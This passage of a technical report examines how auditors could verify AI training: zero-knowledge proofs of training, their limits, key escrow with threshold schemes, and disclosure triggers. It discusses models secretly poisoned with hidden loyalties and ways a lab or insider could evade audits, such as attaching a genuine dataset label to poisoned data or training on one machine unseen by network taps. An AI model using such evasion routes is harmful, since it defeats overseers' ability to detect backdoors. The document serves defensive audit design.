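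Careless rounding can ruin a model. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a model scores two answers 0.5 and 1, then divides each score by their total, 1.5, to get probabilities of one third and two thirds. In fixed-point with a scale factor of 1,000, these divisions become 500 ÷ 1,500 and 1,000 ÷ 1,500, which round to 0 and 1, leaving all the probability on the second answer. ZkAudit avoids this by multiplying by 1,000 again before dividing, so that the first result is 333. Always rounding down also lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points compared with rounding to the nearest number. With these corrections and a scale factor of 2¹⁵, the image classifiers' accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training, but each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the proving time.

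A fixed-point proof describes a different computation from the one the GPUs performed. As with replays on different hardware, the small differences build up over a long run, so the proof would end with weights that don't match the lab's model. The lab could train in fixed-point from the start, but leading labs use chips built for floating-point. Alternatively, the proof can imitate floating-point rounding, but then proving each operation takes far more computation.

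*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, in which the lab and the auditor both calculate approximately. The auditor accepts any result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one and almost always rejects a result further away than a larger distance Δ. The approach is so far theoretical. Before relying on it, an auditor would need to know that a change smaller than Δ can't plant a hidden loyalty in the model.

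### What later systems prove

Researchers have moved from tiny models to language models in three years, but partly by proving less. *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), compares its system with several earlier ones. The oldest, by Garg and others (2023), handles logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and others (2024), handles an image classifier. *ZKPROV*, by Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), handles language models. The figures below for Garg and others and for Kaizen come from *zkLLMPoT*.

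| System | Statement proved | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | The weights came from training on the committed data | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus 62 to make the commitment | 350 MB | Fixed-point |
| Kaizen | One training step was correct | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | Fixed-point |
| ZkAudit | One training step was correct | 3.5 million | Up to 5.5 minutes per image | 9 KB | Fixed-point |
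| ZKPROV | An authority signed a dataset's label, and the lab subtracted two sets of weights correctly | 8 billion | 1.5 or 122 seconds | Not given | Whole numbers modulo a prime |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model gets a certain score on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB | Fixed-point |

Kaizen and ZkAudit prove the training itself, so their proving time grows with the number of steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving 2,000 steps of Kaizen's small classifier would take about 20 days. If proving time also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving as many steps for a 7-billion-parameter model would take almost 40 years on one machine.

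#### ZKPROV

ZKPROV is much faster because its proof contains no training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a label that includes the Merkle root of an approved dataset. A company trains a public model further on this data and answers users' questions with it. For each answer, the company proves four things:

- It holds a valid signature on a dataset label.
- It correctly subtracted the original weights from the new ones.
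- It correctly multiplied the differences by certain random-looking numbers and added up the results.
- A hash ties the label to this question and answer.

Namazi and colleagues claim that this links the model to the approved dataset, but nothing in the list requires the new weights to come from that dataset. A dishonest company could train on poisoned data, attach the hospital's genuine label, and complete all four proofs truthfully. The paper's formal definition of forgery covers only labels that the authority never signed.

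The speed is also unclear. One table gives 1.45 seconds for a model with 32 layers, while a comparison with other systems gives about 122 seconds, with no explanation of the difference.

#### zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues are explicit that they prove a property of the finished model and not its training history. Their audit works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model, such as how well it predicts a text, and a range of acceptable scores.
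2. The lab commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text.
4. The lab runs the model on it and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

The computation required doesn't depend on how long the lab trained the model. The lab commits to the weights once for each model, which takes about two to three and a half minutes. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof about 512 tokens of text takes 131 seconds, and checking it takes less than half a second. But Liang and colleagues got these figures by adding up timings for separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer. The proof is about a copy of the model with rounded weights, so the auditor would also have to confirm that this copy behaves like the one customers use.

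For an auditor looking for secret loyalties, this improves on testing through an API because the lab can't substitute a clean model during the audit. The auditor still has to know what to test for, as in Lamerton and Roger's audits. The system is more useful when the auditor has a suspect file, such as the poisoned conversations from a former employee's laptop. If the model predicts those conversations unusually well, it may have been trained on them, and the auditor can check this without access to the training data.

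A lab could use the same techniques to have a language model rate its training data and prove the result. If the 60,000 post-training conversations have about 1,000 tokens each and the lab splits each one in two, the proofs would take one GPU 57 to 82 days at the speeds in the table. Ten GPUs could finish in about a week. At the same speeds, proofs for 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data would take at least 38,000 years of GPU time. The lab would also need to adapt the protocol, because the auditor currently sees the model's input, which here would be the training data.

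### Could a lab prove a leading training run?

The June 2026 proposal *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites a 2025 estimate by Baker and others that proving a training run would have an overhead factor of about 5 × 10⁵. For a $100 million run, the proof would cost $50 trillion. Baker and others also expected that the lab would be unable to keep its architecture secret.

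Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this assessment of existing systems. They think a different design would keep the architecture secret and add about 2–10% to the cost of training, plus a fraction of a percent for the proofs. Most of the saving comes from proving only random samples. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, checking 4,605 of the 16.8 million entries reduces the work by a factor of about 3,600. Building floating-point operations directly into the proof system reduces it by another factor of 11. Each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 constraints, which are the small equations that a proof checks.

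The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the lab commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification. The specification describes one complete training step, including the layers, the number formats, the data order and the random seeds.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The lab performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the specification to a program that the lab's machines can actually run.
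3. At every step of the real run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer, and the lab publishes the Merkle roots in a chain.
4. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, record hashes of the messages that the lab's servers send to one another.
5. The auditor signs the latest entry in the chain, which fixes everything before it. Only then does the auditor pick a random step, one of its intermediate results and 4,605 entries to check.
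6. The lab loads the weights from that step and runs it again. It proves that the chosen entries match the published roots, follow from the declared operations and, for results that the servers exchanged, agree with the tap.

A program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine produces the proofs. It only checks the numbers that the GPUs supply and doesn't repeat the training step. The auditor learns the model's number of layers and its approximate size.

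The lab can also commit to limits beforehand, such as a maximum amount of computation or a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. The proofs then keep a running total and fail if the run exceeds a limit.

#### What the taps add

Without the taps, every record would come from the lab, which could train one model and publish a consistent but invented record of another. An honest rerun produces exactly the same network messages as the original run, so the auditor can compare the rerun's messages with those the taps recorded. Ideally, the auditor owns and installs the taps. A cheaper option is to use programmable network cards that sign their own records, but the auditor must then trust the cards' signing keys and firmware, much as with an enclave.

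The taps capture only traffic between servers, not traffic between the GPUs inside one server, so an insider could run a small training job on a single machine without the taps detecting it.

#### What the samples can miss

If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 entries has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing them all. Poisoned data may affect fewer entries. If an insider adds one poisoned conversation to a batch of 2,000 and otherwise lets the system record everything accurately, the record differs from the declared data only where the batch enters the model, and only in about 0.05% of the entries there. A sample of 4,605 of those entries has a 90% chance of finding the problem.

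But the auditor also has to pick the right step. As with replays, a small random sample of a long run will probably miss a handful of poisoned steps.

#### Estimates and measurements

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, but nobody has run the system at that size:

| Source of overhead | Share of training cost | Basis |
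|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% | Tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimized software, compared with 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 TB) | Under 0.1% | Calculation |

Large runs often split each layer among several GPUs. The existing settings that make this repeatable reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89%, so the estimate depends on new software. To let the auditor check steps older than the last 100, the lab would have to store far more weights or replay the run from an earlier checkpoint. GPUs also occasionally make undetected errors, and the proposal has no settled way to distinguish these from tampering.

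Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to correct each weight. They write that nobody has proved it in zero knowledge for a model with a million parameters or more, and that failing to do so would force them to redesign the protocol. This seems to overlook Kaizen and ZkAudit, which both handled larger models, although in fixed-point arithmetic, and a floating-point version has yet to be shown.

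The proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a small share of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as later additions and start with dense pretraining because it is the simplest case and all later training builds on it. For an auditor of a model's goals, the most serious gap is that the proposal doesn't cover post-training. A proof of pretraining would still help by showing that the lab began post-training from a model with a known history.

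### Tests that the lab has already seen

A proof about a model's behavior can be correct and still mislead the auditor. Luck and colleagues show that if a lab knows the test data in advance, it can prepare a model that passes the test but lacks the desired property on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography still works as intended, because the committed model does pass the test.

A review of nine published schemes for certifying models found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of these don't fully specify the test data but suggest public datasets, which a lab can study beforehand.

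The remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The lab should commit to the model and data first, and the auditor should then draw the test from a source the lab can't predict. Liang and colleagues follow this order for the weights, but their protocol shows the lab the test text during the audit, so the auditor needs new text for the next model.

### Choosing the question

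Even a complete proof that *W* = Train(*D*) doesn't show that *D* is clean. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoned data as one of ZkAudit's two main limitations. The other is that the model's architecture is public.

The auditor can ask further questions about the data, but the lab has to run each program itself, so it sees what the auditor is looking for. An enclave could hide this from the lab. Proofs also work only if the lab still has the files and is willing to cooperate, so they don't replace a deposit.

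An auditor who reads the conversations might notice something unexpected, but a proof covers only the property that *F* tests. Suppose the auditor asks how many conversations encourage users to break the law for any of 25 named politicians, and the lab proves that the answer is zero. If the poisoned conversations favor the lab's chief executive, who isn't on the list, the proof is still correct but doesn't reveal them.

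## Who holds the keys that open a declaration

If somebody outside the lab holds the keys, an auditor can still open the deposit when the lab stops cooperating. But that person could also leak the lab's secrets, or keep the deposit closed as a favor to the lab.

### The master salt and the decryption key

A declaration with an encrypted deposit has two opening keys. One is the master salt *s*, which regenerates the salt of every item but contains none of the data. Its holder can use it to check files obtained elsewhere. Suppose the custodian also stores the list of leaf hashes (1.9 MB for 60,000 conversations), and investigators find a suspicious conversation on a former employee's laptop. The holder of *s* computes the leaf hash the conversation would have at each of the 60,000 positions and looks for a match in the list. The other conversations stay secret. A dishonest holder could use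 the same method to test guesses about a short grading prompt.

The decryption key *K* opens the deposited copy, including the salts. Anyone with *K* and the encrypted files can therefore read every item and check it against the root without *s*.

Losing *K* does more damage than losing *s*, because the deposit contains the salts and can't be read without *K*. A leak of *K* is also worse than a leak of *s* if the thief has the files. It therefore makes sense to give the two keys to different holders and to allow the use of *s* under less strict conditions, since *s* can only be used to answer questions about text that the auditor already has.

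### Five candidates

The lab is the safest holder against theft, because it already has the artifacts and leaving the keys with it creates no new target. But the lab is also the suspect, and it could deliberately lose a key to keep a declaration from being opened. Some commercial services of the 1990s offered a compromise. According to *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, customers chose one or more escrow agents from a list of participating companies, and the agents received parts of the customer's key. This suits a company worried about losing its own key, but an auditor would have less confidence in agents the lab picked.

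A paid auditor understands the material and has a reputation to protect, and a contract can make it pay for mistakes. Vice President Gore (1994) wrote that private companies should be able to hold escrowed encryption keys, and that holders should be strictly liable for releasing one without legal authority. If the same rule applied to an AI lab's keys, an audit firm that wrongly refused to release one would pay nothing. If the lab also paid the firm's fees, refusing would be the easiest way to keep the client. The contract should penalize both wrongful release and wrongful refusal, and the fees could come from a fund that all labs pay into.

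A government body has legal power over the lab, long experience of guarding secrets and no need for the lab's fees, but it has a conflict of interest if the model is secretly loyal to the government's own leaders. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that every institution now able to evaluate leading models sits inside the US executive branch. The labs also depend on that branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. A lab might therefore bias a model to please officials who never asked for it. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own evaluator. They accept that agencies have every reason to look for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, and object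 only to relying on them to find loyalties to the executive itself. An executive agency with the only key could keep evidence of those loyalties sealed.

The US government answered a similar objection in 1994, when it planned to hold the keys to encrypted phone calls. Some public commenters had said that the government couldn't be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the system gave much stronger protection than the existing standard, and that officials could decrypt calls only with legal authority, under procedures that the Attorney General reviewed. It treated the choice of key holder as a policy question, separate from the technical standard. NIST's reply is a reasonable answer to fears of theft or of a rogue official, but it doesn't help when the suspects run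 the executive branch, because the Attorney General works for them.

A court is independent of the lab and, at least in principle, of the executive. It hears both sides before it orders a disclosure, and it can punish anyone who disobeys. But courts have few staff who could look after a cryptographic key for ten years, and they usually act only when somebody brings a case. They are also slow. The New York Times waited eight months for an approved way to inspect OpenAI's training data. A court is probably more useful for ordering other keyholders to act than for holding a key itself.

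A non-profit trustee could exist solely to hold the keys, under a charter that forbids it from taking money from labs. It would still have to pay for security that can withstand state-backed hackers. NIST estimated that the 1994 system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, although that system had to handle keys for many devices. A trustee that needed even a tenth of this would depend on its donors, some of whom might own shares in the labs.

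### From the Clipper chip to "Keys Under Doormats"

The phone system that NIST was defending used the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Denning and Smid explain the procedure in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the program, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

1. When officials programmed a chip, they gave it a unique key and split a copy of the key into two parts. Either part alone was useless.
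2. NIST kept one part and the Treasury kept the other.
3. Investigators who wanted to decrypt a call sent both agencies a certification of their legal authority, and a government attorney confirmed the wiretap.
4. Officers from both agencies took their parts to a special machine, which combined them and decrypted the calls.
5. When the authorized period ended, the investigators erased the key and sent both agencies a confirmation.

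The designers also separated duties. Escrow officers watched the programming but couldn't program chips, and they had no machine for decrypting calls, so one corrupt agency couldn't listen in by itself. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, and the Attorney General had chosen them (Department of Justice, 1994).

Users could also cheat. The researcher Matt Blaze showed that the owner of an early prototype of a related device could find a false access code in about 42 minutes. The receiving device would accept the message, but the escrowed key wouldn't open it. An auditor faces the same risk if a lab deposits random noise. Denning and Smid expected the production devices to block Blaze's attack by pausing or locking after too many faulty codes.

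Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The government stopped pushing for key escrow in 2000, and the official copy of the standard records its withdrawal in October 2015.

By 2015 the debate over access to encrypted data had returned, because the FBI's director and the British prime minister wanted access to encrypted messages and phones. In *Keys under doormats*, fifteen security experts (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argue that quick and reliable access requires very sensitive keys that are always available. An insider can abuse such a key, and a thief who steals it can read everything it protects. They cite a case from Greece, where unknown attackers used a phone company's built-in wiretapping interface to listen to 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The final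 version of Clipper was supposed to let investigators decrypt calls within two hours. The demand for such speed rules out the usual precautions for valuable keys, which are to store them offline and split them among several holders.

Escrow for a lab's declaration differs from escrow for police access in several ways. Clipper would have exposed the private calls of people who weren't suspected of anything, while the deposited artifacts belong to the audited lab, which knows about the deposit and can negotiate its terms. There are only a few leading labs, compared with the millions of apps and devices that worried Abelson and colleagues. Police wanted access without the target's knowledge, which makes such systems hard to test, but an auditor can run test openings in front of the lab. An investigation into a model trained two years ago can also wait a few weeks, so the holders can split their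 keys and keep them offline.

Some of the objection still applies. Post-training data may include conversations from users who never agreed to a deposit. A holder who can open the files at any time, for any reason, also has the standing access that Abelson and colleagues warn about. The lab and the auditor therefore have to agree in advance on the conditions for using a key.

The key holder can also change. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, point out that an untrustworthy government may replace a trustworthy one and suddenly recover everybody's keys. They propose locking each key in a "time capsule", a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. If each conversation's key took one machine-hour to recover, opening a sample of 300 would take 300 machine-hours, and opening all 60,000 would take nearly seven years on one machine. That delay would restrain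 a small audit firm, but a government with 1,000 machines could open them all in two and a half days.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

Clipper needed both parts of a key, so losing either would have made the key unrecoverable. With a threshold scheme, the lab splits a key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can recover it and fewer than *t* learn nothing about it. The best-known method, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, builds on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

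Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* mod 17

where "mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, and each holder receives another point on the line:

- Holder 1: *f*(1) = 12
- Holder 2: *f*(2) = 17 mod 17 = 0
- Holder 3: *f*(3) = 22 mod 17 = 5

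Any two holders can now work back to *x* = 0:

- Holders 1 and 2: 2 × 12 − 0 = 24, which leaves 7.
- Holders 2 and 3: 3 × 0 − 2 × 5 = −10, which is 7 after adding 17.
- Holders 1 and 3: between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the line changes by 5 − 12 = −7, or 10 after adding 17. The slope is half of that, 5, and 12 − 5 = 7.

Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits that point, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits. To require three holders, the lab adds a random multiple of *x*², which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine.

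The lab could sabotage the scheme by handing out points that don't lie on one line. To let holders check their shares, it publishes *g*⁷ and *g*⁵. As in verifiable encryption, nobody can feasibly recover the exponents when they are of realistic size. Holder 3 checks that *g* raised to its share equals *g*⁷ × (*g*⁵)³. The exponents here also wrap around at 17, so 7 + 15 = 22 becomes 5, which matches holder 3's share.

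### One holder or several

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of compromise during the term of the deposit, through theft, bribery or coercion, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when somebody needs the key. If the holders are independent, a thief facing a 3-of-5 scheme has to compromise at least three of them:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The auditor is locked out if at least three are unavailable:

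10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

| Holders needed | Chance that enough are compromised to open the deposit | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Requiring every holder to take part in opening a declaration protects it well against theft, but if one holder loses their key, the declaration can't be opened. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, had to void an online election for this reason. It needed all three trustees to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude, and one irretrievably lost his key (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the rerun, the IACR chose a 2-of-3 scheme. According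 to heise online's *WTF*, it also replaced the trustee and set a procedure for handling the keys. Two trustees can now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 scheme would have stopped two trustees from decrypting the result on their own and still tolerated two lost keys.

### When the holders aren't independent

The low figures in the table are correct only if the holders fail independently. Suppose three of the five work for the same company, and there is a 2% chance that its management orders them to hand over their shares. The chance of an unauthorized opening then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, and the other two holders cannot prevent it. Bellare and Goldwasser warn about this kind of dependence in the workplace, where employees rely on their employer for a living and new managers may abuse keys that their predecessors did not.

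A shared paymaster is a danger mainly because a lab with something to hide gains from keeping the deposit closed. The lab already has its own files, so it gains nothing from stealing the opening key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it can keep the deposit closed by persuading three holders to refuse. If the lab pays all five, it doesn't need to bribe anyone, because each holder may worry about losing the next contract. The lab shouldn't have a share either. If it held one of the five and refused to use it, the auditor would need three of the remaining four holders, and the chance of being locked out would rise from 0.86% to 5.2%.

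Holders in the same country may all have to obey the same government. If all five are American, one federal order could force an opening or forbid it. Abelson and colleagues ask whether the United States and China could ever agree on a single escrow agent. A threshold scheme makes such an agreement unnecessary, because each country could hold two shares and a neutral organization could hold the fifth. Neither government could then open the deposit or block an opening alone, but either could do so with the neutral holder's help.

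The same reasoning applies inside one country. An audit firm, a non-profit trustee, an agency that answers to Congress, an executive agency and a foreign institute could each hold one share. Before accepting such a list, the auditor should find out who employs, funds and can give orders to each holder, and make sure no single party controls three of them. The auditor should repeat this check regularly, since the audit firm may win a large consulting contract from the lab, or the trustee may gain a new donor.

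Holders can also collude when they don't answer to the same authority. Three people who know their shares could meet and recover *K*, and nobody else would know. Written shares in sealed envelopes offer little protection against this, so the holders need a way to use their shares without being able to read them.

### Opening one item without rebuilding the key

If the holders recover *K* to open 300 conversations, whoever runs the computer they use can copy *K* and open the other 59,700. With threshold decryption, each holder does part of the computation separately, and nobody assembles the full key.

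The lab encrypts each item's key separately with a joint public key, *g*⁷ in the example. It picks a fresh random number *u* for each item, computes *A* = *g*ᵘ and masks the item's key with *A*⁷, which it can compute as (*g*⁷)ᵘ. To open the item, somebody needs *A*⁷:

1. Holder 1 computes *A*¹² and holder 2 computes *A*⁰, using their shares as exponents.
2. The auditor squares the first result and divides it by the second, which gives *A*²⁴.
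3. Since the exponents wrap around at 17, this equals *A*⁷. The auditor removes the mask and decrypts that one item.

Neither holder learned the other's share, and the auditor learned *A*⁷ but not 7. *A*⁷ is useless for opening any other item, because each item has its own *A*. A holder can also attach a short proof that it used its real share, so a captured holder can't spoil an opening without being identified. The holders can generate the shares jointly, so that the complete private key never exists anywhere.

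The IACR's election software already worked this way. Each trustee computes a separate "decryption share", according to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. The technique is therefore in practical use, although counting votes takes far fewer decryptions than opening a large dataset.

### Hardware and witnessed ceremonies

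A hardware security module is a small tamper-resistant computer that stores a key and uses it on request but is designed never to reveal it. If each holder's share is inside such a module, three dishonest holders can still open items, but only by using the modules, which can keep a log. The holders should use different makes, because a flaw in a shared model would expose all five. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) mentions a study that stressed the importance of such variety for the internet's domain name system.

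That system has used split keys and public ceremonies for years. One key at its top, the root key, lets computers check that the internet's address book is genuine. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the rules for protecting it include the following:

- Three of seven "crypto officers" must be present to activate a module containing the key. They come from separate organizations with no connection to the operator.
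- Each inserts a credential, such as a smartcard. The PIN for all the smartcards is 11223344, which the policy openly prints, so the protection comes from the cards and the guarded building.
- The backups are encrypted with another key. Seven people hold shares of that key, and any five can recover it.
- Once a year, each of these seven must prove that they still have their share.
- Staff keep backup devices in signed, numbered, tamper-evident bags. If they lose track of one while distributing a new key, they must treat that key as compromised and never use it.

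The officers usually meet four times a year and follow a script. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) provides for internal, external and staff witnesses. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) documents a meeting in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April 2026. The agenda was to sign the next quarter's working key and destroy two old modules. Anyone could watch live, and IANA posted the audit footage afterwards. Things still go wrong. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described one ceremony as the first in two years without an exception to the script.

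The holders of an AI lab's keys could follow a similar script. They would meet in a room without a network connection, check the written order against the list of items to open, and connect their modules one at a time. A witness would compare the number of decryptions in each module's log with the number of items on the list. The auditor would then check the opened items against the declaration's root. Cameras could film everything except the screen that shows the data. IANA's policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice, which would be fast enough for most audits.

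Misuse of an opening key is harder to notice than misuse of the root key. Someone who forges a signature with the root key has to show it to other computers to benefit from it, but someone who secretly decrypts a grading prompt can benefit just by reading it. The modules and their logs therefore matter more for a lab's deposit than for the domain name system.

### Replacing holders and destroying keys

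Over a ten-year deposit, some holders will retire, go bankrupt or turn out to have a conflict of interest. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the replacement of one crypto officer for the domain name system in October 2024 and two more in February 2025. Departing officers can hand over the keys to their safe deposit boxes, but a former holder of a secret share might keep a copy, so the remaining holders should also change the shares.

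The holders can replace their shares without changing the secret. In the example, they add 3*x* to the line, which leaves its value at *x* = 0 unchanged. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 15, 6 and 14. Holders 1 and 2 still recover 2 × 15 − 6 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. But if someone steals holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one, they get 2 × 12 − 6 = 18, which is 1 instead of the secret. Each holder can contribute part of the added slope, so nobody has to know the secret or the other holders' shares. The holders must destroy the old shares, because any two of those still recover 7.

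Holders can also replace the shares before too many go missing. If the yearly check shows that one of five holders has lost a share, the other four can issue a new set, but if three have lost theirs, nobody can recover the key from the shares. IANA requires written recovery procedures for losses of this size, and its working modules contain another copy of the backup key. Holders of an AI lab's keys would have no such copy unless they made one, and that copy would give thieves another target.

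At the end of the term, the holders destroy the keys. Under IANA's policy, a replaced root key stays in storage for 30 days, after which staff must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. Nobody may archive it. For a lab's deposit, destroying three of the five shares would be enough in principle, but the holders should destroy all five in case somebody copied one. Witnesses who confirm that a module has been destroyed still can't confirm that no copy of its share exists, so it helps if the shares never left the modules in readable form.

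The lab will want the keys destroyed early, since every year adds to the risk of theft. But a secret loyalty may pass from one model to the next if the lab builds new models from an old model's weights or trains them on its answers. If the holders destroy the keys to a 2026 deposit in 2029 and an auditor finds a loyalty in a descendant of that model in 2030, the auditor will again depend on whatever files the lab has kept. The holders should therefore keep the keys until the lab has retired the last model descended from the declared one, plus a few years for investigations.

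## What events trigger disclosure

Three of five keyholders can open a lab's deposit, but they also need to know when to do it. A contract that lets them open it "after a serious problem" is little help. The lab and its accuser will disagree about whether the problem was serious, and the holders, who are neither judges nor AI experts, will probably do nothing.

A usable trigger is a rule with six parts:

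1. Event: what has to happen, in terms that two strangers would apply in the same way.
2. Declarer: who decides that it has happened.
3. Evidence: what the declarer must show the keyholders.
4. Scope: which items the keyholders open.
5. Recipient: who sees the items.
6. Deadline: how long the parties have, and what happens if one of them refuses.

Under one possible rule, a model fails a loyalty test if it favors the same politician in at least 20 of 200 conversations and a comparison model does so in at most 2. The comparison is necessary because even an untrained model can give loyal-looking answers, as Lamerton and Roger found. An evaluator from an agreed list would declare the failure after a second evaluator had reproduced it. Within 14 days, the keyholders would give the auditor access to the grading rubric and 300 random post-training conversations. If the lab obstructed the keyholders,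 the auditor would report a failed audit.

### Eight kinds of trigger

The same six parts work for very different events. The sample sizes and deadlines here are only examples:

| Event | Declarer | Evidence | First opening | Recipient | Deadline and consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine random check | A public randomness beacon, on a fixed date | None | 300 random conversations | Auditor | 7 days; failed audit |
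| Serious incident | The lab, a victim or a regulator | Logs that link the harm to the model | Training tasks and rubric for the behavior involved | Auditor | 14 days; failed audit and loss of a bond |
| Failed test for hidden behavior | An evaluator from an agreed list | A result that a second evaluator has reproduced | 300 random conversations and the rubric | Auditor | 14 days; failed audit and loss of a bond |
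| Whistleblower's report | A review panel | A statement that names a run, file or date | The named items, mixed with random ones | Auditor | 14 days; failed audit and loss of a bond |
| Regulator's demand | The regulator | A written demand that cites a legal power | Items that the power covers | Named officials or experts | Date in the demand; fine |
| Court order | A judge | The signed order | Items in the order | The parties' outside experts | Date in the order; contempt of court |
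| Sale or insolvency | The keyholders | A public filing or merger notice | A random test opening | Auditor | 30 days; failed audit |
| Passage of time | The calendar | None | Items on an agreed schedule | Auditor, later the public | Date in the schedule; failed audit, unless release is automatic |

Routine checks don't require an accusation, and they give the keyholders practice. If 250 of 60,000 conversations are poisoned, a random draw of 300 has a 71% chance of including at least one. Four quarterly draws raise the chance to more than 99% while showing the auditor only 2% of the data.

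The lab shouldn't be the only party that can declare an incident, because it may not know that one has happened. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

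Whistleblowers can tell an auditor where to look, which random sampling can't do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. But opening a file can expose the source. If only five people knew about the file and the keyholders open nothing else, the lab can narrow its search to those five. Opening the file's conversations together with several hundred random ones makes it harder for the lab to tell what the auditor was looking for.

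If a lab is sold or becomes insolvent, the main risk is that the evidence will be lost, because a buyer may stop paying the custodian or creditors may sell the storage. The first opening of the deposit therefore only tests that it still works, and the contract should require any buyer to take over the lab's obligations.

### From one record to publication

Nobody can make an auditor forget a grading prompt, so the first opening should be the smallest one that can settle the question. In order of intrusiveness, the keyholders could open:

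1. One record, with its inclusion proof, for the auditor.
2. A random sample of records.
3. A complete small artifact, such as a grading rubric.
4. The whole post-training dataset, in an inspection room.
5. The reward model and the weights, on an isolated computer.
6. Any of these for a regulator or a court, whose staff and experts then also see them.
7. Any of these for the public.

Each increase in disclosure should require a finding from the previous step, much as Philippe and colleagues propose for nuclear sites. Suppose an agreed program in an enclave scans 60,000 conversations and normally raises about 60 false alarms. The rule could be that the keyholders open the flagged conversations if the program flags more than 90. An honest lab would exceed that number by chance in roughly one audit in 10,000. If someone had added 250 poisoned conversations and the program detected 40% of them,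 it would flag about 160 conversations, including the false alarms. The auditor would then read the flagged conversations, and a second rule could be to open the whole dataset if at least five of them were poisoned.

Publication is rarely necessary to detect tampering. It makes the most sense for old artifacts with little commercial value, or when the public has reason to distrust everyone who has seen the evidence in private.

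### Release clauses in software escrow

Software escrow contracts have contained similar rules for decades. The agent typically releases the source code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt, closes down or stops maintaining the program. A typical release works like this:

1. The customer sends the agent a written notice that names the condition.
2. The agent forwards the notice to the supplier.
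3. The supplier has a fixed period, often ten business days, to object.
4. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

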